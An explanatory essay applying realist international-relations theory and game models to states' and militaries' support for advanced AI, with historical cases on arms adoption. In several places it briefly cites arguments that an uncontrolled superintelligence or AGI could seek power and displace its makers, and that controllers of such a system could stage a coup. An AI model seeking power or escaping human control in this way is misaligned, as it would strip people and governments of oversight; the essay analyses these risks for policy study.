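# Relative Advantage and the Support of States, Militaries and Companies for Advanced AI

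## The claim, and the terms it uses

The relative-advantage claim is that states, armed forces, rulers and companies support a new technology only insofar as it improves or protects their position against rivals. A "power" here is any of these actors. The idea comes from the realist school of international relations, which holds that states must watch how strong they are compared with their neighbours because no government above them keeps the peace. The claim extends this reasoning to generals, to rulers who fear losing office, and to firms.

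Advanced AI here means AI able to do most intellectual work at or above expert level. Writers also use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing, and superintelligence to mean AI far more capable than any person. Much of the public argument is about winning and losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals. Such statements fit the claim, but leaders may talk of winning to raise money or votes, so their conduct is better evidence.

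### The argument in five steps

1. A power's safety, profit or hold on office depends on its position against rivals.
2. It therefore values a technology by its effect on that position.
3. So it supports a technology that improves or protects the position, and obstructs the rest.
4. Advanced AI may shift positions greatly, and it may also escape or displace those who hold it.
5. So support for advanced AI is conditional, and agreements about it last only where they leave no party worse placed, or where all parties face loss.

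Steps 1 to 3 would apply equally to the battleship or the power loom, but step 4 is specific to AI. People hope or fear that AI will give its holder a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large and lasting enough to dominate all rivals. But the holder might gain nothing. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond human control might itself end up on top of the international order. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AGI will absorb and seek power, and will not hand it to whoever built the system.

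Displacement can happen even if the AI obeys the people who control it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a superintelligence could overwhelm foreign armies, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over everyone else at home. That would make a successful coup far more likely, so a president who funds such a system may be replaced by whoever controls it.

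The strong version of the claim uses the word "only", so one clear case of a power backing a technology for some other reason, such as curing a disease with no rival in view, is enough to refute it. The weak version replaces "only" with "mainly". It accepts that powers are also moved by curiosity, public health, prestige and greed, but holds that when these motives conflict, a power's position relative to its rivals usually decides the matter. Confirming or refuting the weak version takes a series of cases.

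### What counts as support, and against whom

Support covers four kinds of conduct. A power may fund a technology. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A power may also permit the technology, by lifting rules or never writing them, or adopt it, by using it in ministries, army units or factories. Finally, it may deny the technology to rivals. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, lists export controls and investment restrictions among the tools of successive US administrations, and notes similar initiatives by China and the European Union.

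These kinds of conduct don't always occur together. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that the United States concentrates on building the most capable models while China may care more about spreading and using them. A government can also let companies build a system that its own army declines to use. Denial is unusual because it costs the denier sales and gives nobody a new machine. A state that cared only about its own income would have little reason to give up those sales, although it might withhold a dangerous technology from a neighbour for fear of accidents.

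The rivals are foreign states, competing firms and domestic challengers, meaning anyone at home who might replace a ruler. The same technology can help against one kind of rival and hurt against another, as the coup example shows. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint written mostly by philosophers, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) concede that their model treats each nation as a single rational actor, although countless smaller games go on inside it. An American governing party, which faces a presidential election every four years, may make short-term choices that run against the country's long-term interest.

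With three sets of rivals to pick from, an observer can explain almost any decision after the fact as a move against one of them. The claim can therefore be tested only if the person using it names the rival and the expected change in position before looking at what the power did.

### Relative advantage and two ideas near it

Suppose North and South each have an income of 100, and a new technology raises North's to 120 and South's to 130. North's absolute gain is 20, but its relative gain, which is its own gain minus South's, is minus 10. North's government would accept the technology if it cared only about absolute gains and refuse it if it cared only about relative gains. Most governments presumably care about both, and the political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote a formula for them in which a coefficient sets how much weight a government gives to a rival's larger gain.

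Comparative advantage sounds similar, but it is a concept from trade theory about what a country gives up to produce one good instead of another. Suppose a worker in North can make 6 machines or 3 tonnes of grain in a week, and a worker in South can make 1 machine or 2 tonnes. South is worse at both, but it gives up only half a machine for each tonne of grain, while North gives up 2. South therefore has the comparative advantage in grain, and both countries gain from trade at any price between half a machine and 2 machines per tonne. The theory doesn't cover whether North should mind if South gains more, which is the question the relative-advantage claim is about.

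### The security dilemma

A state's position is relative to that of others, so one state's gain can be another's loss even when nobody intends harm. Political scientists call the result the security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis (1978) gives the classic treatment in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of that article, the idea is the key to how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. The dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a data centre that helps a government harden its own networks looks much like one that helps it break into someone else's. Rendall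 and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead.

### Three games

Such situations can be written compactly as games. North and South each choose to hold back or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rank the four outcomes from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with North's number first. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, sets out the payoff orderings of the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, and defines deadlock. He notes that only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once.

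In the prisoner's dilemma, each side likes best to race alone:

| | South holds back | South races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| North races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South holds back, North gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If South races, North gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. North does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for South, so both race and get 1 when they could each have had 2. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise. A familiar defence of racing, that we would gladly stop but they would carry on, has this form. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the defence this way in order to dispute it. Oye explains that repeating the game can make cooperation possible, because a side that cheats now loses partners later. Abraham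 and colleagues doubt that the standard version of this remedy fits AGI, which would arrive once and end the game.

In the trust dilemma, each side likes joint restraint best:

| | South holds back | South races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| North races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here North should hold back if South does, and race if South does. Both outcomes are stable, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the numbers stand for real amounts and not just ranks, North should hold back whenever it thinks South is more likely than not to do the same. A larger payoff from joint restraint lowers the probability North needs. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone (their table fits this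 description only if the column player's payoff is listed first). With those payoffs, North should hold back if it thinks the probability that South will do the same is above one in nine.

Deadlock differs from both games in that there is nothing to negotiate:

| | South holds back | South races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| North races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, both sides race and neither regrets it, because each prefers an open race to joint restraint. Deadlock can also arise when only one side has this preference. From outside, it looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race in either case. Inspectors and penalties can help both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, but in deadlock they would be enforcing an agreement that at least one side does not want. Oye, following a warning by Harrison Wagner, advises anyone who sees conflict to suspect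 deadlock before asking why the sides failed to act on a common interest.

### How a shared risk changes the game

Oye observes that a change in payoffs can turn one game into another. The RAND model shows how this might happen with AI. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that skimps on safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with a lower probability, *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

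Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When that exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it falls short of *c*, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and here it has the ordering of a trust dilemma. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that the extra prize is 2:

| What happens | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
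| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

Racing alone is the best outcome when the cost is 1, but joint restraint is best when the cost is 3, even though the prize and the rivalry are the same in both columns. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

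In the 2025 model, holding back against a rival who races is never wise, however great the harm, because one reckless country is enough to bring all of it on both. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. For two equally capable states that assign losing a value of zero and face little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome until loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a trust dilemma. Beyond that, each does better to pause even if the other races.

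Other facts about AI could push the players towards deadlock. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, countries collect ordinary returns from better AI until AGI arrives. If joint acceleration yields more per round than joint caution, and AGI seems far off, those returns can outweigh the risk, and both countries would rather race than agree to joint caution.

The shared cost also shows that step 5 is ambiguous about whether powers want relative position for its own sake or as a means to something else. If a power cares only about the gap between itself and its rival, a loss that falls equally on both sides gives it no reason to stop, even if that loss is extinction. In the table above, accelerating alone puts it 4 ahead whether the cost is 1 (7 against 3) or 3 (5 against 1). Agreement "where all parties face loss" makes sense only if powers want position as a means to the safety,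 profit or office of step 1. The strong version also needs this reading, because the second half of its conclusion can't hold without it.

Finally, the players respond to the risk as they see it. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and so to treat the expected harm as near zero. Even a government that takes the danger seriously may race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of fatal loss of control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers subjection to China as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence. If the 20 per cent fell to 5, for example because of inspections the government trusted, it would do better to hold back.

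## When a state refuses a benefit because a rival gains more

When a government turns down a profitable deal because its partner would profit more, the refusal is strong evidence for the relative-advantage claim. Realists expect such refusals. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of modern realism, argued that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" and not just whether both sides will benefit. If the gains split two to one, the side with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. This risk exists even if neither side is hostile when they sign, because neither knows what the other will want later.

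Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this argument against liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who held that states can cooperate without a world government if rules and repeated dealings keep them from cheating. Grieco thought cheating was only half of the problem. A state may trust its partner to keep every promise and still refuse to cooperate because the partner would end up stronger. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes his rule that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners gain more, even when its own gain is large.

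### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote a state's value for an outcome, U, as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the difference between them. If k is zero, only absolute gain counts. Grieco likens k to a term in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly fear of another state drives a state to match its weapons. He expected k to vary with the relationship, but to stay above zero even between allies.

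Suppose a deal gives state A 3 and state B 5, and each gets 1 without it. Let k be the weight each state puts on the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. A values the deal at 3 − 2k and no deal at 1, so it refuses once k exceeds 1. B values the deal at 5 + 2k because it comes out ahead, so it wants the deal at any k.

Either side might also break the deal. Say that A gets 6 and B nothing if A alone cheats, and that B gets 7 and A nothing if B alone cheats. A's values are then:

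| Outcome | Gains (A, B) | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A cheats | 6, 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Both keep the deal | 3, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| No deal | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B cheats | 0, 7 | 0 | −3.5 | −10.5 |

When k is 0 or 0.5, A is in a prisoner's dilemma. When k is 1.5 for both states, the game becomes deadlock for A but remains a prisoner's dilemma for B.

Concern about the gap makes a state harder to hold to an agreement even when k is well below the level at which it would refuse to sign one. Suppose the two sides deal every year, and B responds to a single act of cheating by never dealing with A again. At k = 0, A keeps its word if it values next year's gains at 60 per cent or more of this year's. That threshold rises to 87.5 per cent at k = 0.5 and 100 per cent at k = 1.

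Lieshout pointed out that the formula and Grieco's rule don't agree. Under the rule, a state refuses a deal that would gain it 25 and its partner 60. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state signs if it expects to gain nothing without a deal. Lieshout also complained that Grieco left out what happens without a deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more than it does and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

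That second complaint matters a good deal for AI. If the lack of a deal led to a disaster worth −5 to each side, A in the example would sign unless its k exceeded 4.

The outcome without a deal may also be unequal. Suppose it would leave B ahead by 4 to 1. A now prefers the deal at every k, because the deal raises its income from 1 to 3 and narrows the gap from 3 to 2. B refuses the deal, again once k exceeds 1, because it adds 1 to B's income but takes 1 off its lead. By this reasoning, the state more likely to refuse an AI agreement is the one that leads and expects to pull further ahead without it.

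Whether a leader thinks that way depends on whether the state values being ahead or only fears falling behind. Grieco denied that realism describes states as wanting the largest possible margin over others. Some do, he wrote, but all are "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear falling behind. A purely defensive B would put no value on its lead and would take the deal for the extra unit of income. The formula doesn't separate the two kinds of state, because it counts a gap in a state's favour as a gain.

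Money can also close the gap. If B hands A 1 unit, each ends up with 4, and A accepts at any k. A partial payment is often enough, and at k = 2, A needs only 0.4. Grieco gives real examples. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to attract them to the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered to provide most of the funds for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. Explaining a refusal over relative gains therefore also requires explaining why the side that gains more did not pay. An obvious possible explanation with AI is that the natural compensation is access to chips or models, which may be what the leader wants to withhold.

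### Powell: when a gain can become a weapon

Grieco's formula takes k, a state's concern for relative gains, as given. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain that concern by the circumstances states face, whereas earlier writers had explained it by what states want. A state that cares only about its own total gain may still refuse an unequal deal if its partner could turn the extra gain into military force and use it against that state.

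An example simpler than Powell's model shows how. A and B have k = 0. Whether or not they make the deal, a second period follows in which each holds territory worth 5. Either can attack. If one does, the winner takes all 10 and each side loses *c*. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the gains from the first period.

With no deal the chances are even, so an attack brings an expected 5 minus the cost, and nobody attacks. A ends with 1 + 5 = 6. With the deal, B wins with probability 5/8, so attacking is worth 6.25 − *c* to B:

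- If *c* is 2, B would get 4.25 by fighting and keeps the peace. A ends with 3 + 5 = 8 and should sign.
- If *c* is 1, B would get 5.25 and has a credible threat. A can expect only 2.75 from a war, and B can demand everything above that. A then ends with 5.75, which is less than 6, so it should refuse.

The two cases differ only in the cost of fighting. The gains are the same, and A never cares about B's income for its own sake. Powell (1996) later tied war to the same mismatch, arguing that one state gains from using force when the existing division of benefits is far out of line with the distribution of power.

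For AI, the main question is how easily a lead becomes military force that a state can use without heavy losses. A model that speeds up office work helps an army only slowly, through growth and taxes, but one that finds flaws in a rival's military software might help within weeks. If Powell is right, a government should share the first kind fairly freely and guard the second, and his argument would not explain a government that guarded both equally. But one general model may do both jobs, which would make it hard to share one capability while guarding the other.

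The United States and China can each do the other terrible harm with nuclear weapons, so *c* is enormous, and on Powell's logic a modest lead in AI should not frighten either of them much. They would have more to fear if AI could make a first strike safer for the attacker, for example by locating submarines or disabling command networks. The extreme case is Katzke and Futerman's superintelligence, which could overwhelm foreign armies. Governments that expect something like it have good reason to care who gains more now.

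### Snidal: what happens when there are more than two

Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) assumes for the sake of argument that states seek relative gains. It finds that this impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less if the situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and even less with more than two competitors.

The earlier deal shows how the number of states can change A's choice. If a third state, C, takes no part and stays at 1, and A compares itself with the average of the others, that average is 3, the same as A gets. With no gap, A signs at any k. Refusing is also riskier, because C might take A's place. If B then got 5 and C got 3, A would be at 1, behind both.

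A numerical example also supports Snidal's point about the starting game. Under Grieco's formula, where k is a state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, Katzke and Futerman's payoff of 2 for racing alone (against the rival's 0) becomes 2 + 2k. Their payoff of 10 for joint restraint stays at 10 because both sides gain equally. So k has to exceed 4 before the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If joint restraint were worth only 3, a k above 0.5 would be enough. Concern for relative gains does little harm when the common interest is large, and the dispute over AI is partly about how large that interest is.

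Grieco replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his main result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal and Powell also described their work as combining parts of realism with parts of its rival, a more modest claim than having refuted Grieco.

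The result in the three-state example depends on the assumption that A worries equally about B and C. If A instead gives three-quarters of its attention to B, it refuses once k exceeds 2. If it looks only at B, the threshold falls back to 1, because a third state affects the decision only if A worries about it.

How far the AI contest has only two main players therefore depends partly on which rivals governments pay attention to. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and politicians in Washington talk about China far more than about any other country. If the contest is seen that way, the two-state result applies, which is unfavourable to cooperation. But other countries hold important parts of the supply chain. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips. Britain, France, Japan,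 South Korea and the Gulf states buy or build systems of their own. If America refuses to sell to such countries, they may turn to a Chinese supplier, just as C takes A's place. So Snidal's argument predicts that either leader will cooperate more easily with third countries than with the other leader, although an agreement between the two leaders would matter most.

### Keohane: rules, and other reasons for refusing

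The institutionalists had never claimed that states get along naturally. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so none has to adjust. Cooperation is needed only when their interests conflict, and it means that governments change their policies to meet one another's wishes, usually after bargaining. The partners need not benefit equally.

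In Keohane's view, this is possible because of international regimes, which are sets of shared principles, rules and procedures for some area of policy. Each act of cooperation or discord shapes what governments expect next. Keohane also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so a regime may survive in conditions too harsh to have produced it. This second argument is of little help with advanced AI at present, because no strong regime for limiting it exists and governments would have to create one amid the rivalry that makes regimes hard to create. Still, modest rules agreed early, while k is low, might last after k has risen.

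Realists and institutionalists disagree less about AI than about trade. Keohane, an institutionalist, allows that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may then resist a deal that benefits them but helps others more. Charles Lipson, another institutionalist, expected states to be sensitive to relative gains in security relationships. Grieco cites both concessions and considers them too narrow. AI has obvious military uses, so Lipson's concession covers it. An institutionalist can therefore expect hard bargaining over AI without giving up the theory.

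Keohane's most useful contribution to testing the claim is a rival explanation. Governments often block trade that would benefit their country as a whole to protect a politically influential industry from foreign competition, even when no one is thinking about power or rank. From abroad this looks like a refusal over relative gains, so a researcher has to find out whether officials feared the partner's growth or only wanted to protect the industry.

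The contrast between absolute and relative gains also has critics. Steve Miller's blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that India took a relative loss in its 1993 border agreement with China by accepting the existing line, since China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. The agreement brought goodwill, but when a good is divided, a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time have less reason to cheat. They also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the stakes of the original terms are higher. A permanent treaty on AI would have this problem in a severe form. Even states that neither distrusted nor especially envied each other could haggle over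 shares for years while the technology advanced.

### Evidence from allies and from voters

To give his realist theory a hard test, Grieco chose economic relations among rich, allied countries, where realism is least likely to hold. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* he cites studies of the first attempt at European monetary union, which broke down between 1972 and 1976. Britain, France, Ireland and Italy had come to think that they bore too much of the burden and West Germany got too much of the gain. Norway opposed a Scandinavian trade arrangement through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then accepted it as it worried less about getting a satisfactory share alongside Sweden. These cases suggest that governments care how gains are divided. But no one thinks Norway feared a Swedish invasion, and both cases fit worries about fairness or vulnerable industries about as well as worries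 about security.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) compares three disputes from the late 1980s over American policy towards Japan, an ally whose industry was catching up fast. They concerned satellites, high-definition television and the FSX, a fighter aircraft that the two countries had agreed to develop together. In each, some American officials or industrialists warned that Japan was gaining at America's expense.

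The American government followed those warnings only part of the time. It reopened a deal it had already made on the fighter and sought tighter limits on the technology passing to Japan. It also pressed Tokyo to open government purchases of satellites to foreign suppliers. But it declined to back the large programme of public support that industry wanted for television. Mastanduno attributes this pattern to the beliefs of the officials in charge and the institutions they worked in. Officials committed to free markets could demand an open market abroad without going against their beliefs, but they could not easily justify a subsidy at home.

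Three cases can't establish a general pattern, and industry lobbied in all of them, so they can't rule out Keohane's rival explanation. The television case is still some evidence against the strong version of the claim, because officials heard the relative-gains argument and did not act on it. The fighter case is better evidence for the weak version, since the United States strained a military partnership over its partner's possible future in aerospace. Washington's later restrictions on chip sales to China tell us less than the dispute with Japan about how widely the theory holds, because any realist would expect a high k toward an adversary.

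Voters may push governments the same way. For *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim ran a survey experiment on the American population. They described trade policies and varied whether Americans or people in the partner country gained or lost. Respondents gave more weight to other Americans than to foreigners. Some of those who saw international relations as highly competitive preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both.

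The experiment gives clearer evidence of motive than any historical case because the researchers set the gains themselves. Respondents who turned down the deal that helped both sides had no factory to protect in the scenario. But their answers had no consequences for them, and they weren't responsible for a budget or an army. The experiment was also about trade, so for AI it can show at most that a leader who presents an agreement as good for both sides may lose some voters for that reason, and that talk of a race probably makes this worse.

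### Status as a separate motive

States also compete for rank, a motive Grieco distinguished from fear. He objected when other scholars described realist states as maximisers of status, because in his account they watch their rivals' gains out of concern for their own security. A government concerned with status might spend heavily on a feat without military use if enough people were watching, but fear would give it no reason to.

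In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018), Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon ask why leading powers pay for projects that they don't expect to bring much military or economic return. They examine the American Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon from 1969 to 1972, and the great fleets that the Ming emperors of China sent across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433 under the admiral Zheng He. They argue that leading powers invest in symbols of superiority to shore up a dominant position, especially when its legitimacy is in doubt.

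Apollo fits this well. In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union had put the first person into orbit, President Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space project promising "dramatic results in which we could win". The following year, in a meeting he recorded, he told the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space." But in 1963 he proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. It is hard to know how serious he was. If he was, rank mattered less to him than cost or the chance of better relations, at least by then.

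No foreign navy in those waters could compare with the Ming fleets, so the rivals who mattered may have been at home. The Yongle emperor, who sent out the first fleets, had taken the throne from his nephew in a civil war, and a stream of foreign envoys bearing tribute could help show that he was the rightful ruler. After 1433 the court stopped the voyages, and China lost its lead at sea without any foreign power forcing it to.

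Both cases fit the relative-advantage claim only if "position" includes prestige. That reading makes the claim harder to test, because a government can describe almost any expensive project as prestigious. It can still be tested if status and fear predict different conduct, and in AI they should. A government moved by fear would fund secure military systems and keep its best results quiet. One moved by status would want famous models, public firsts and a leading international role, and might care little whether its army could use any of it. Most governments will do some of both.

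Concerns about status and security also need different remedies. Powell's reply doesn't apply to status, because a high cost of war doesn't make second place less humiliating. Snidal's may not apply either, if only the top rank counts. But an agreement can provide prestige. A country that joined a shared programme as a visible equal, or hosted the body that ran it, might get much of what it wanted from racing. That wouldn't help a government that mainly feared its rival's next model could break into its military networks.

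## Why armed forces adopt some technologies and resist others

Armed forces exist to be stronger than their opponents, so the relative-advantage claim should fit them best. They generally adopt weapons that work, but they have also rejected better weapons, sometimes for years and despite good test results.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains the general pattern with a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism, which depends little on what people want. Some technologies help the groups that use them win wars or grow rich. Those groups conquer or outgrow their neighbours, who then copy the technology or disappear. In the long run the technology spreads everywhere, even to countries whose people dislike it and would have given it up if everyone else had done the same.

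Suppose that in each generation a state that refuses a new weapon has a 20 per cent chance of either losing to a neighbour that has it or giving in and adopting it. Whether or not anyone likes the weapon, only about 11 per cent of the refusers are still holding out after ten generations. If the chance is 2 per cent, about 82 per cent are.

The spread of a weapon is poor evidence of why states adopted it. Even if half of them took it up for reasons other than advantage, it would still spread, and an observer of the surviving states would think they had all been seeking an advantage.

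Dafoe limits the theory mainly by scale. Competition may leave little choice over centuries and across many rival states, even though a historian who studies one ministry for ten years will find politics, habit and accident. The theory also applies only where competition is intense enough to punish refusal, and it explains little about the exact form a technology takes. It can become circular if a weapon is called advantageous merely because it spread, so the advantage has to be measured separately, for example by counting hits on a target. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019), an article on how military historians explain change, warns that they can fall into determinism without stating it.

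### Japan's retreat from firearms

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades warlords were fielding gunners by the thousand. The Tokugawa family won the war and destroyed its last serious rival in 1615. According to Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, then put gunmaking under licence and ordered fewer and fewer guns. The samurai thought it shameful that a peasant with a gun could kill a trained swordsman, and they returned to the sword. Perrin wanted readers who feared nuclear weapons to see that a country could choose to give up a weapon.

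Historians of Japan doubt much of the story that the country gave up guns. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) describes a countryside where guns remained common because farmers used them against wild animals. Regional lords kept armouries and gunnery instructors. But guns largely stopped improving, and many samurai in the 1840s still trained with matchlocks much like their ancestors', long after European armies had replaced theirs.

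Dafoe's theory fits this second version fairly well. Tokugawa Japan had more than two centuries without a major war at home or abroad, so it lost almost nothing each year by keeping old-fashioned guns. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853. Within fifteen years, lords from the south-west had bought modern rifles and overthrown the shogunate, and the new government soon built a conscript army on Western lines. The shoguns' licences also fit the relative-advantage claim, because they kept guns away from domestic rivals. Japan is a poor precedent for giving up AI, since it never fully gave up guns and was isolated in a way that no major power is now.

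Premodern societies may offer stronger cases. *No True Scotland*, a newsletter essay by criticalmaas, collects examples of such societies whose technology developed in surprising ways, and argues that more paths were open than people tend to assume. It also considers the objection that these examples may have little bearing on the modern world, where states watch each other far more closely.

### Who makes an armed force change

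Selection among states can take generations. Change within an army or navy depends on officers with careers to consider, and two political scientists disagree about what motivates them.

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argues that armed forces left alone prefer the methods they know and guard their independence. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders intervene, often with the help of a maverick officer who supplies the expertise they lack. In 1937, with the German air force expanding, the British minister Thomas Inskip pressed the Royal Air Force to put fighters ahead of the bombers its leaders preferred.

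Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives civilians and mavericks much less credit. In peacetime, he argues, a service changes when respected senior officers decide that war is changing and open a route to high rank for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933, did this for American naval aviation. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for qualified flyers. Ambitious officers learned to fly, including Ernest King, who earned his wings at 48 and later led the Navy in the Second World War. Rosen replies that British air force officers had worked on air defence for years before ministers took an interest.

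If Posen is right, armed forces should reform in response to danger, under pressure from outside the military. Rosen's view implies that reform should take about as long as a junior officer needs to become an admiral, and that outside pressure alone will achieve little. Both could be partly right, since a threat could determine when reform starts while promotions determine whether it lasts.

### Continuous-aim gunfire in the US Navy

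The best-known case of military resistance comes from the historian Elting Morison's (1950) account of naval guns. Before 1898, a gunner on a rolling ship set his gun for the range and waited until the roll brought his sights onto the target. He had to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Telescopic sights existed, but the recoil drove them into the gunner's eye.

That year Percy Scott, a British captain, watched his crews shoot badly in a heavy sea and noticed that one man shot better than the rest. Without realising it, the man was working his elevating wheel to follow the target as the ship rolled. Scott changed the gears so that every gunner could do the same, mounted the telescope so that the gun's recoil did not move it, and rigged up a small moving target for daily practice.

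William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900. He tried it on his own ship and wrote thirteen official reports about it over two years. Morison puts the gain in accuracy at about 3,000 per cent in six years, though he asks readers to take his word for it. He also reports that in 1899, five American ships fired for five minutes each at an old hulk 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice in total. Six years later, one gunner hit a target 75 feet by 25 fifteen times in a minute at the same range. Comparing one gunner's best minute with a squadron's ordinary shooting is unfair, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

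Officials in Washington first ignored Sims and filed away his reports. He then made his language deliberately offensive and sent copies to other officers, which forced a reply. The Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the guns, answered that American equipment was as good as British equipment, so the crews must be at fault. It added that continuous aim was impossible because five men could not turn the elevating gear fast enough to match a ship's roll. The bureau had tested this on dry land, where the gun's inertia could not help the crew as it does at sea. Scott's ships were already using the method. Officials then called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence.

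Some of the reasons were personal. Sims was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, and the men who read his reports had designed the equipment he was criticising. The Navy had also just beaten Spain with the old gunnery, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots, about 1.3 per cent, had hit. Morison's remark that superiority in war is relative applies directly to the relative-advantage claim. The officials were content because they compared the Navy with the enemy it had just defeated. It was far behind Scott's British ships, but Britain was not an enemy.

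Morison thinks the main underlying reason was that a navy is a society built around its weapons, and its members sense that a new weapon will change their ranks and routines. They were right in this case, as the gunnery officer had been a minor figure but after 1903 became one of the most powerful people on a ship, which soon affected promotions.

Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for six years. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, dates the Navy's standard use of the method to 1905. Morison concluded that no armed service can reform itself.

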